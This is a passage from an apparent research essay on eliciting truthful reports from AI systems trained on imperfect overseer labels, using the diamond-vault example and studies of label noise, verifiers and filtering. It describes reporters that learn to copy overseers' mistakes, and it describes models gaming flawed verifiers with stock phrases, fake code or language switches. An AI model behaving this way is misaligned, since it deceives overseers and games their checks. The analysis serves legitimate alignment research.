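As the models trained on more forum data, their loss on people's subjective preferences soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, but the largest model kept improving on questions with a definite right answer. Larger models that had seen more forum votes gave less weight to length and formatting, which many of the people and AI judges in the tests still rewarded. Wang and colleagues suspect that this mismatch explains part of the problem. Raters also differ from one another, and no model can predict a vote that depends on who is voting unless it has some information about the voter.

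Knowing whose preferences are being predicted seems to help. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) represents each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared scoring functions. On PRISM, a dataset of individual preferences, prediction improved steadily with model size and the amount of data. Some of what looks like noise in a pool of anonymous votes is therefore predictable variation between people. This makes the 31% of votes that the largest *WorldPM* model missed a poor estimate of the errors that would remain in predicting a single, consistent overseer.

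### How well quick models predict slow judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to the vault. The overseer was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. The researchers trained much smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its verdicts on answers to a wide range of instructions. Some of the small models gave a verdict immediately, while others reasoned first, having been trained on the overseer's written reasoning as well as its verdicts. The accuracies below are for an 8-billion-parameter model choosing the better of two answers.

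| How the small model answers | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 79.8% | 90.0% |
| After reasoning | 85.0% | 94.8% |

Training halved the quick model's errors, leaving it wrong on about one verdict in ten. Reasoning reduced that to about one in twenty.

In a second task, the judge gave each answer a mark from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 100 on their scale for perfect agreement and about zero for agreement no better than chance. Training raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first from 42 to 88. An 8-billion-parameter model that reasoned first reached 80 when its reasoning averaged 43 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 86 with 200 tokens and 89 with 982. The first roughly fivefold increase in reasoning therefore added 6 points and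 the second added 3, and the larger model came within a point of the top score without any reasoning. Size also helped the reasoning models, as a 4-billion-parameter model with full-length reasoning scored 86.

Training on the judge's written reasoning also helped. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 89 with the reasoning and 86 when trained only to match the marks. Developers who exclude the overseer's reasoning from the training data might therefore leave the predictor with a few more errors, although the difference was less than one point at 4 billion parameters.

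Chance variation in a judge's verdicts limits how accurate any predictor can be. In *OSReward*, running the same judge again on the same input changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. Even a perfect model of such a judge would miss between 3% and 9% of the recorded labels, depending on whether the changes were spread thinly over many questions or concentrated in a few close calls. Liu and colleagues avoided most of this variation by switching off the random element when gpt-oss-120b produced its verdicts. Its close calls may still have depended on details that no small model could foresee, which would limit such a predictor much as chance would.

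A predictor that was wrong about the overseer's verdicts 5% or 10% of the time would disagree with the overseer more often than a truthful reporter would, provided that the overseer made fewer mistakes than that and the AI system knew the answers. The experiment can't test whether the overseer makes so few mistakes, because it treats the judge's preferences as the standard of quality. The judge is also a single model that wrote at most 8,192 tokens per verdict, which is far less computation than an overseer would use if it could put the computation of a million answers into each label. Such an overseer could be much harder to predict, or it could nearly always reach the same verdict as a shortcut.

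### Where the misses fall

Wang and colleagues found that their models' errors in predicting forum votes depended heavily on answer length. Voters usually preferred the longer answer. Very early in training, a model correctly predicted 82% of the votes for the longer answer but only 57% of those for the shorter one, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the data again. The models' predictions also followed length more closely than the voters did, though less so as the models grew. A predictor that relied on shortcuts in the vault would be expected to fail in the same way, learning the usual pattern quickly and the exceptions slowly.

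The reward models also made more errors on hard questions. In some tests they had to pick the correct one of two answers, so the labels marked which answer was correct. After the same further training, the 72-billion-parameter model was right 83% of the time on competition mathematics but only 64% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 80% and 58% of the time.

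Under the rule for which errors count, a predictor's errors on rare cases and on hard cases differ in how much they favor truthful reporting. In the rare case where a short answer is correct and a long one is wrong, the AI system may well know which is correct, so truthful reporting does better than a predictor that judges by length. When a reward model gets a graduate-level science question wrong, an AI system of similar ability may not know the answer either, in which case the error gives truthful reporting no advantage.

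## How do random label noise and the overseer's own mistakes change the comparison?

A recorded label can be wrong because the overseer reached a false verdict or because of noise, such as a labeller clicking the wrong button or an AI judge giving a verdict that it would not repeat on a second run. How an error affects the comparison depends on whether any feature of the question predicts it. If none does, neither reporter can anticipate the error. If one does, an approximate predictor may learn to give the wrong answer that the label rewards, while a truthful reporter disagrees with the wrong label every time.

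### Random flips

Suppose that chance flips a share η of the yes/no labels after the overseer has reached a verdict, and that a reporter's answers differ from the verdicts on a share m of the questions. The reporter disagrees with the label if it missed the verdict and the label survived, or if it matched the verdict and the label flipped. Its new rate of disagreement is

m(1 − η) + (1 − m)η = η + (1 − 2η)m.

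As long as η is below one half, the reporter with the smaller m still disagrees with fewer labels. Subtracting one reporter's disagreement rate from the other's cancels the first η and leaves the original difference multiplied by 1 − 2η.

In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, the truthful reporter disagreed with 200 verdicts and the approximate predictor with 500. If random noise flips 10% of the labels, they disagree with 1,160 and 1,400 labels, so the truthful reporter's advantage falls from 3 percentage points to 2.4. The whole change comes from the 660 questions on which the two reporters differ. Before the noise, the truthful reporter matched the label on 480 of these and the predictor on 180. The noise flips 48 of the 480 labels and 18 of the 180, so the truthful reporter now matches 450 and the predictor 210, a lead of 240 questions.

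A smaller advantage takes more labels to detect. Score each question +1 if only the truthful reporter matches the label, −1 if only the predictor does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the advantage A, and the variance is D − A², where D is the share of questions on which the reporters differ, here 6.6%. The advantage stands two standard errors above zero once the number of labels reaches

n = 4(D − A²) / A².

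To tell two finished reporters apart, an observer would need about 290 labels without noise, about 450 with 10% noise, about 1,830 with 30% noise, and about 7,330 with 40% noise. Telling them apart is much easier than training one into the other.

Random noise can change how the reporters rank under log loss. The table assumes that each reporter lowers its stated probabilities just enough to allow for the noise.

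| Reporter | Labels missed, no noise | Labels missed, 10% noise | Log loss, no noise (nats) | Log loss, 10% noise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, equally sure on every question | 200 | 1,160 | 0.098 | 0.359 |
| Predictor, equally sure on every question | 500 | 1,400 | 0.199 | 0.405 |
| Predictor, certain on 9,000 questions and undecided on 1,000 | 500 | 1,400 | 0.069 | 0.362 |

Without label noise, the predictor that identified which verdicts were doubtful had the lowest loss, because it could assign full confidence to the other 9,000. With 10% noise, no label warrants more than 90% confidence, and the truthful reporter has a slightly lower loss than that predictor. Their losses are equal at a little over 5% noise. But 10% noise also cuts the truthful reporter's lead over the uniformly unsure predictor by more than half, from 0.10 nats per question to 0.046. If the truthful reporter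 takes 8,000 more bits to describe, as in Christiano's illustration, its lower loss would offset those bits after about 120,000 questions instead of 55,000.

Noise on this scale is realistic for a single AI judge. If every verdict were equally likely to change on a second run, the inconsistency of the judges in *OSReward* would correspond to random noise of 3% to 5%, which would reduce a truthful reporter's advantage by roughly 6% to 9%.

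Experiments with language models give similar results. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic checker called a verifier marks them, and training makes answers like the better-marked ones more likely. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used this method to train Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with three tests for each program. With probability p, they inverted all the test results for a problem at once. An answer that deserved a mark of r therefore earned p + (1 − 2p)r on average, which is the same formula as above.

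With no noise added to the verifier, training raised the average test score from 0.487 to 0.890. The score stayed within one percentage point of 0.890 at every noise rate tested up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are rough because there were only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference from the noise-free score is 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

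The distribution of the errors mattered as well as the average mark. At 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues also tried flipping each test result separately, which leaves the average mark unchanged. The best score was 0.854, against 0.891 when they flipped whole groups. The training method compares each answer with the others for the same problem. Flipping whole groups occasionally reverses that comparison, whereas separate flips repeatedly disrupt it. The experiment with separate flips had only two runs.

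*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a general condition from *Rate or Fate?* (2026) for learning from a randomly noisy verifier. Perfect learning is possible if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and training collapses if it accepts wrong answers more often. When the verifier rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones at the same rate, η, the difference between the two acceptance rates is 1 − 2η.

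### Mistakes that a predictor can learn

Each new overseer mistake that the predictor learns to copy reduces the truthful reporter's lead by one question. In the example, 1,000 random flips reduced the lead by 60, so one learnable mistake reduces it about as much as 17 random flips.

Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction between systematic mistakes, which an agent can learn, and noisy ones, which it cannot predict. They argue that noisy mistakes may leave an agent with an incentive to be honest. Their theorems concern "robustly capable" agents. They define an agent as a rule for how to behave under any change in its environment, and call it robustly capable if that behaviour earns the highest expected score after every such change.

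Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. It learns that the wind gauge has jammed and will always show no wind. If its score depends on the real weather, a robustly capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

Theorem 5.1, described earlier, shows that learnable mistakes in training make every robustly capable agent dishonest. Theorem 5.2 shows that the danger remains even if the evaluator never errs in training, as long as it would err in some other situation. If the training method does not favor any one of the agents that are robustly capable on the training data, it may produce a simulator instead of an honest agent. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in a training set as working or faulty, yet miss subtle faults planted in later programs. An agent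 that reports faults and an agent that predicts the engineer's labels would both score perfectly in training.

Theorem 5.1 describes what must happen at the optimum, and Theorem 5.2 only what may happen. In both, a simulator is any agent whose answers match the evaluator's best guess, however it arrives at them.

Neither theorem ranks reporters that fall short of the optimum because their computation is limited. In the 10,000-question example, suppose the 180 mistakes the predictor copies are the only ones anyone could foresee. A reporter that knew the truth and also foresaw those 180 mistakes would match 9,980 labels. The truthful reporter matches only 9,800 and the approximate predictor only 9,500, so neither is robustly capable. Theorem 5.1 correctly implies that the best reporter is dishonest, but the truthful reporter still matches more labels than the approximate predictor.

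Limited computation also breaks the tie in Theorem 5.2. If the overseer made no mistakes in training but the predictor still missed 480 verdicts, the truthful reporter would match every label. The theorem would then apply only to dishonest reporters that also matched every verdict in training, perhaps by working out the truth first.

Whether a mistake is learnable therefore depends on the predictor. The definition that Friedl and colleagues use puts no limit on the work needed to foresee a mistake. If the patient team inspecting the vault misreads the 73rd of its hundred tests because of an odd interaction with the 12th, a full simulation of the team would reproduce the mistake, but a predictor that relies on shortcuts might not be able to tell it from random noise. The team's mistake after the transistor attack is easier to predict, because a predictor only needs to notice that the picture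 looks normal. Laborious oversight protects a truthful reporter from mistakes that arise deep in the overseer's reasoning, but not from mistakes that a simple rule can predict.

### Noise that depends on the question

Many labelling errors are partly predictable. An annotator may mislabel 5% of clear photographs and 30% of blurred ones, so a predictor can learn where errors are likely without knowing which labels are wrong. Let η(x) be the chance that the label for question x differs from the verdict. The truthful reporter's expected lead is then

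(the sum of 1 − 2η(x) over questions where only it matches the verdict) − (the same sum over questions where only the predictor does).

This can reverse the order even when η(x) never reaches one half. Suppose the vault's overseers record their verdicts on a form that is set to "safe" by default, and they forget to change it for 35% of their "gone" verdicts. Suppose also that 1,000 of the 10,000 verdicts are "gone", including all 480 that only the truthful reporter matches, and that the 180 mistakes the predictor copies are all "safe" verdicts. The truthful reporter's lead becomes 480 × 0.3 − 180 = −36, so the predictor is now ahead. The form corrupts only 3.5% of the labels, but it changes the lead more than random noise of 10% did, which reduced it by only a fifth.

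The same thing could happen if annotators make the most mistakes on hard questions. Those are probably also the questions where an approximate predictor fails to predict correct verdicts, so the noise would be concentrated in the labels that favour truthfulness.

For a reporter that gives a single answer, the best guess still changes when the error rate passes one half. If labels of some recognisable type are wrong 30% of the time, the truth is the best guess and the mistakes are not learnable in Friedl and colleagues' sense, but at 60% the false answer is the best guess. Log loss, which scores probabilities, rewards knowledge of the overseer well below one half. On questions whose labels are wrong 30% of the time, a reporter that assigns the truth a probability of 98% has an average loss of 1.19 nats, while one that assigns it 70% has a loss of 0.61. Friedl and colleagues leave this case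 out because their agents give a single answer without probabilities.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, tested how human errors depend on the question. They paid people to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with three people labelling each image. About 18% of individual labels were wrong. Some errors depended on the category, as when people confused trucks with cars. The researchers also divided the images in each category into five groups of similar ones, and found that the errors differed between groups far more than chance would explain.

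They also trained image classifiers on the human labels and on artificial labels. The artificial labels had the same error rate for each category, but their errors did not depend on the individual picture. The accuracies below are for ordinary training, without any method for handling noise. Training on correct labels gave 92.9% accuracy.

| Labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
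|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three people | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| A wrong label wherever any of the three gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

At 9% noise, the artificial errors lowered accuracy by less than one point and the human errors by about five. The networks also memorised wrong human labels more readily than wrong artificial ones, which Wei and colleagues attribute to people's tendency to err on misleading or ambiguous images. The accuracy gap was only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred categories. Some of the human labels counted as errors there were not really wrong. For example, people tended to choose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, while the official label is usually "flatfish".

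### Learning the annotator

A model can also improve its score by learning who produced the data. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three sets of language questions in which a few paid workers had written most of the examples. They trained BERT, an early language model, with and without a tag identifying the worker. The tag raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA (science questions) and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI (questions about whether one sentence follows from another). The gain on the third set, CommonsenseQA, was 1.7 points and could have been due to chance.

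The model could often identify a writer without the tag. When Geva and colleagues trained it to recognize the five most productive writers in CommonsenseQA from the text alone, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect. On MNLI, it scored below 0.5. Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by up to 23 points when the test questions came from workers who had written none of the training questions.

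These workers wrote both the questions and the answers, so their habits showed in the wording. An overseer who only judges questions from elsewhere would leave fewer clues of this kind. If the overseer also chose and phrased the questions, as in the vault, a reporter could pick up similar clues.

An overseer's habits can help a predictor even when they aren't mistakes. Christiano and colleagues point out that if developers train a model to predict people's answers, anything arbitrary in those answers lets a simulator reach a lower loss than an honest reporter. For example, two overseers might both know that the diamond is gone, but one writes "stolen" and the other "missing". A yes/no format removes most of this variation.

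More capable models may copy more of the overseer's mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. Human review of the suspect labels showed that most of the errors were systematic, not random. The researchers then compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet test photographs that had a wrong label and a clear correction.

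| Classifier | Rank by agreement with the wrong labels | Rank by agreement with the corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large, a large network | 1st | 29th |
| ResNet-18, a small network | 34th | 1st |

The classifiers had not trained on these photographs, so the large network could not have memorised the wrong labels. It had apparently learned patterns of error that the training and test labels shared. Correcting the errors barely changed the ranking on the whole test set, where only 2.9% of the labels had such errors. If about 9% had, ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but ResNet-50 would still have scored higher on the original ones.

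The reversal is probably exaggerated. A classifier that matches a wrong label can't also match the correction, so the two rankings tend to run in opposite directions. Northcutt and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 to help find the suspect labels, which favours classifiers that make similar judgements. They suggest that developers may have chosen the designs of larger networks partly by their scores on the flawed labels. Still, if the pattern holds for reporters, a more capable predictor would miss fewer correct verdicts and copy more false ones, and both changes would reduce the truthful reporter's advantage.

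### Language models and flawed verifiers

Some researchers had reported that language models learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one of the datasets behind that claim were right. They removed these answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on 12,769 problems with wrong reference answers. Its accuracy was 9% lower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 8.5% to 10% lower on other contests than when it was trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

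The wrong answers came from the same base model, so the verifier often rewarded mistakes that the model already tended to make. Zhu and Kang think training strengthened those mistakes instead of leading the model to explore better reasoning. An honest reporter that shared the mistakes would agree with such labels, and training would not correct it.

Human errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. These figures measure performance on the real task, so they don't show how often the models learned to reproduce the errors.

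A wrong reference answer in mathematics is less harmful than a wrong yes/no label in one respect. It rewards only one of countless false numbers, which the model may never produce, whereas a wrong yes/no label always rewards the false answer.

Real verifiers tend to err in particular directions. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), language models acting as judges give too much credit to incorrect solutions, while rule-based checkers reject correct ones. Plesner and colleagues replaced their program tests with language models that guessed whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.900 when the tests were actually run, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier. Each result comes from a single run, and the two verifiers differed in both how often they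 erred and the kinds of errors they made.

Egashira and colleagues studied the amount of verifier error separately from its pattern. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals. Training with a perfect verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. They then gave the verifier specific flaws.

| Flaw in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
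| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Stalls below the level reached with a perfect verifier |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below that level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

With the verifier that accepted near misses, almost every answer earned full marks by about the 50th of 500 training steps, which left little to learn from. The model that learned to write "Certainly" mostly still did the arithmetic correctly, but the one that learned to write "python" began writing imitation code followed by an invented result.

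The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but final accuracy was worse. The one-sided flaw apparently pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

The effect of an overseer's mistakes depends partly on how freely the model can choose what it writes. In one test of two models on arithmetic, the verifier rejected every correct answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software, so both could keep improving at arithmetic. A reporter limited to yes and no cannot get around a mistake this way, because when the overseer rejects the true answer, the only other answer is false. But it also cannot change its style, as the arithmetic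 models did, in a way that makes the overseer's mistakes more common.

How readily training exploited a flaw depended on how often the model already did what the flaw rewarded and whether that behavior went with correct answers. Egashira and colleagues tested this with three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's initial answers. The less common phrases that went with wrong answers tended to die out before they did any harm. Phrases that went with correct answers spread, and true accuracy stalled. In the vault, calling the diamond safe whenever the picture looks normal would be common from the start and usually correct, so a reporter could easily learn it.

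## Can better labels or a more forgiving loss keep overseer mistakes from favouring the predictor?

An overseer's mistake favours the predictor only if it affects the training loss. Developers can try to prevent this by correcting labels, discarding doubtful ones, or changing the loss so that it ignores mistakes. Christiano and colleagues left data errors to an appendix because they saw many promising ways to remove or tolerate them, and thought that training's built-in bias towards simulating people was more likely to be a fundamental obstacle.

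Their example limits on the error rate are still very strict. If 10,000 examples are enough, the rate must be well below one in 10,000, as mentioned earlier. They also consider collecting a billion examples without a single error, which requires a rate of about one in a billion. Even at that rate, if errors are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the billion labels is wrong.

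These figures assume a predictor that makes no mistakes of its own, so nothing in the labels favours the truthful reporter. If the predictor does make mistakes, the truthful reporter can stay ahead despite some errors in the labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, it stays ahead until the predictor copies 480 overseer mistakes, or 4.8% of the labels, though this limit falls as the predictor improves.

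### Four ways to handle a bad label

One remedy is to compare answers instead of requiring an exact match. For each answer the reporter gives, developers generate an alternative and ask the overseer to compare the two. The loss is 1 if the reporter's answer is unambiguously worse and 0 otherwise. This loss penalises an honest answer only when the overseer confidently prefers a false one.

This works poorly for probabilities. If the diamond stays in the vault, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance did worse than one that gave it 90%, but a single outcome doesn't make 10% unambiguously wrong. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling one specific version of events from the predictor and asking the reporter about that version. In each version the diamond is either there or not, and developers can estimate probabilities from many samples.

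Another remedy is to train an AI critic to point out how the overseer might be wrong. The overseer may then often be too unsure to give a verdict, which is acceptable as long as enough confident verdicts remain. Christiano and colleagues expect the critic's task to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict the truth and people's judgements. But a sophisticated enough AI might be able to make people doubt anything, so the researchers imagine using the critic within a larger scheme, such as a debate between AI systems.

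Developers need labels free of any mistake the AI can identify, so the critic doesn't have to catch every mistake. In one of the earlier posts, Christiano imagined people who miscount the chairs in a room because one is hidden from view, and who miss it again when they study the video. If the AI doesn't know about the chair either, the wrong label doesn't harm honesty.

Learning from fewer examples would also help, since developers could then check each one more carefully. But some ways of speeding up learning favour the simulator. For instance, sharing parameters with the predictor might give the reporter a ready-made model of people. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that a truthful reporter may need a lot of data, because the hardest cases are those where translating the predictor's knowledge is complicated.

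The last remedy is to find the few labels that matter most and recheck or discard them. Suppose developers hold out some questions on which a simulator and a truthful reporter would disagree. If a few bad labels are turning the reporter into a simulator, they should have an unusually large effect on its answers to these questions. Influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more, could find those labels.

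With an approximate predictor, though, some of the most influential labels may be correct. A reporter that relies on shortcuts gives a low probability to the label recording the patient team's discovery of flaw 9, and that label pushes training toward the truth. Discarding surprising labels instead of rechecking them would remove it.

### Two processes for labelling the same questions

Christiano had earlier proposed using a careful overseer to expose the mistakes of a careless one. The plan has five steps.

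1. In the simple process, a person answers each question directly.
2. In the complex process, developers gather camera footage, answers from many people and records from computer programs, then make their best effort to find the right answer, perhaps with the help of AI models.
3. Questions that the simple process seems to answer correctly form a small dataset.
4. Developers add cases in which the complex process has caught the simple one making a mistake, perhaps a tenth as many as the small dataset contains. Some can be hypothetical situations generated by a model.
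5. They train the reporter to match the labels in the enlarged dataset.

In the vault, the simple process could be a guard who glances at the footage, and the complex process could be the patient team.

| Case | Label: is the diamond there? | Model that predicts the guard | Model that predicts the team | Truthful reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flaw 9, added because the guard missed it | No | Yes | No | No |
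| The transistor attack, which fools both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The added cases rule out the model that predicts the guard but not the model that predicts the team, which gains an advantage if anything like the transistor attack gets into the data. Developers can't add cases that expose the team's mistakes, because they don't know where those mistakes are.

Christiano hoped that complexity would count against the surviving model. That model can't easily simulate AI assistants as large as itself, so it may need a trickier method, such as working out the equilibrium of a game played by several models like itself. Christiano thought this might take more bits to describe than predicting the guard, though not necessarily many more. The biggest worry was that predicting the guard efficiently might require equally complicated methods.

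The plan also had to offset the extra complexity of honest answers. Christiano gave the model two outputs that must agree on the small dataset, but only one output has to fit the enlarged dataset. Requiring agreement narrows down how people in the model's world use language, and in the illustration this saves enough bits to offset the complexity of the honest output.

Christiano called the necessary assumptions "somewhat-heroic":

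- All three models fit the small dataset, and both the truthful reporter and the model of the complex process fit the enlarged one.
- The simple process takes fewer bits to predict than the complex one, even for a model that already contains the honest output.
- The small dataset is rich enough to determine how people use language correctly.
- The simple and complex processes would usually agree on the small dataset anyway, so a dishonest pair of outputs saves few bits by agreeing.

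Christiano added that several of these could easily fail, and that some other combination of outputs might do better. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, written after further work with Christiano, found many problems with the two-output method. A dishonest model can save bits by using the second output to enforce some other condition, such as the consistency of its picture of the world. If an honest model does the same, the remaining savings may no longer make up for the extra bits that honest answers require.

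The predictor's remaining errors would also help the plan. Christiano assumed that the model of the complex process fits every label, so only its complexity is penalised. A predictor that only approximates the team would get some of the added cases wrong, which would raise its loss directly. Cases that fooled the guard are probably harder than average for shortcuts, so adding them should produce more errors that favour truthfulness.

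### When filtering removes the advantage

Developers might instead keep only the questions on which the overseer is reliable. This reduces overseer error, but those questions may also be the easiest to predict. In the 10,000-question example, the truthful reporter leads by 300 questions because the predictor fails to predict 480 of the overseer's correct verdicts and copies 180 of its mistakes. Filtering widens that lead only if it discards more of the copied mistakes than of the missed correct verdicts.

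The table applies some invented filters, with the predictor's answers held fixed. The wrong labels include a few that the predictor fails to copy.

| Questions kept | Wrong labels | Correct verdicts missed | Mistakes copied | Truthful reporter's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2.0% | 480 | 180 | 300 (3.0 points) |
| 8,000 to which a critic raises no objection | 0.5% | 380 | 30 | 350 (4.4 points) |
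| 7,000 on which the overseer is fairly confident | 0.9% | 150 | 60 | 90 (1.3 points) |
| 5,000 on which the overseer is most confident | 0.6% | 20 | 30 | −10 (−0.2 points) |

The critic helps because it flags specific mistakes. It might flag an attack that the overseer never tested for without objecting to the overseer's discovery of flaw 9. Filtering by confidence is less selective, because an overseer tends to be confident when the footage looks ordinary, which is also when shortcuts work. The filter discards most of the difficult discoveries but keeps some undetected transistor attacks, because nothing about them looks doubtful. The strictest filter cuts the error rate to less than a third of its original level, but the predictor still comes out ahead.

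A filter can discard some hard questions and still leave the truthful reporter with the lower loss. If it keeps half of the copied mistakes, the truthful reporter's loss stays lower as long as the filter also keeps more than 19% of the missed correct verdicts. If the filter removes every question on which the reporters differ, their losses are equal again, and which reporter training produces depends on some other preference in training.

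Correcting a label is better than discarding it. When developers correct a mistake that the predictor copied, the truthful reporter gains a match and the predictor loses one, so the truthful reporter's lead grows by two questions. Correcting the label also keeps the hard question in the dataset.

### What a forgiving loss forgives

A loss that counts only confident verdicts works much like a filter. Suppose the overseer is confident about 90% of its correct verdicts that the predictor misses, but only 25% of its mistakes that the predictor copies. The truthful reporter's lead then rises from 480 − 180 = 300 to 432 − 45 = 387. If the overseer is instead confident about only 10% of those correct verdicts and 50% of those mistakes, the lead becomes 48 − 90 = −42.

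Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how the overseer reaches its verdicts. A team that finds direct evidence of flaw 9 will probably be sure of it, however long the search took. A team that reaches the same verdict by weighing dozens of weak clues might not call the opposite answer unambiguously worse. A team whose hundred tests all came back clean may be very confident that the diamond is safe, even after a transistor attack.

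Some losses decide which labels to forgive by looking at the model's own answers. *LiNC* (2026) describes one that gives each label an adjustable amount of trust, α, between 0 and 1. If the model gives the recorded label a probability p, the loss is

α × (−ln p) + (1 − α) × H,

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how unsure it is. Gradient descent lowers α whenever −ln p is greater than H, meaning that the label surprises the model more than its own uncertainty would lead it to expect.

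Suppose an approximate predictor is 95% sure that the diamond is safe, and the team correctly records that it is gone. The loss on that label, −ln p, is about 3.0, and the entropy of the prediction, H, is about 0.2, so training comes to rely less on the correct label. With a truthful reporter, the same rule would make training rely less on the mistaken label after the transistor attack. The loss therefore tends to preserve whichever reporter training has produced. *LiNC* relies on the tendency of networks to learn easy, clean patterns before they memorise wrong labels, but a predictor's shortcuts are also easy patterns.

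### Tests of filtering

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured a drawback of filtering by confidence. They had a small language model answer each mathematics question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers were most consistent. They then trained a larger model on the small model's answers. Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but it lowered the average difficulty of the questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale and the share on counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. As the filter became stricter, the larger model's performance rose and then fell.

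Shi and colleagues recovered some of the discarded questions by having the newly trained larger model answer them, again keeping only consistent answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 75.2% after ordinary training on the small model's answers, 80.3% with filtering, and 81.5% with filtering and the recovered questions. Relabelling questions this way is riskier when developers are trying to train an honest reporter. If the first round has produced a predictor of the overseer, it may make the same mistakes each time it answers a hard question, and a consistency test won't catch them.

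A filter can also use the internal activations of the model that supplies the labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from a weak model's activations whether its answer was correct. They then trained stronger models on the answers with the highest scores. The weak models in the table had 0.6 billion (Qwen3) or 1 billion (OLMo2) parameters.

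| Task and stronger model | Randomly chosen weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| General knowledge, OLMo2 13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

This filter also tended to select easier chess puzzles. To test the effect of difficulty alone, Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose puzzles of the same difficulty without selecting for correct labels. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then scored 24.8%, compared with 25.4% with the filter and 22.1% with random puzzles. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 35.9%, slightly worse than with random puzzles. Easier puzzles therefore explain much of the filter's benefit for the small model but none of it for the large one.

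The filtered labels were far from meeting ARC's tolerances. Judged against the official answers, 2% to 5% of them were wrong in three of the four main tests, and 31% on a set of harder mathematics problems. Some of the chess moves counted as wrong were better than the official answers. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues set a threshold to keep the error rate below 10%, only 16% of the available labels remained. The method also needs some questions with known answers, and it worked less well when the type of task changed.

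Keeping hard questions sometimes trains a more capable model than keeping easy ones. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), a comparison of ways to assemble training data for reasoning models, the most effective filter for programming questions kept those that a language model rated hardest. Developers who want residual errors to count would have a similar reason to keep hard questions, provided that the overseer can still answer them.

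### Tests of finding and correcting bad labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested ARC's suggestion about influential labels on reward models. They took 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. They estimated how much each label raised the model's loss on a separate set of trusted comparisons, in which the better answer was short. A flipped label ranked as more harmful than an unflipped one about 80% of the time, and 71% of the time when labels were flipped to favour flattery. Other methods that scored each label reached about 60%.

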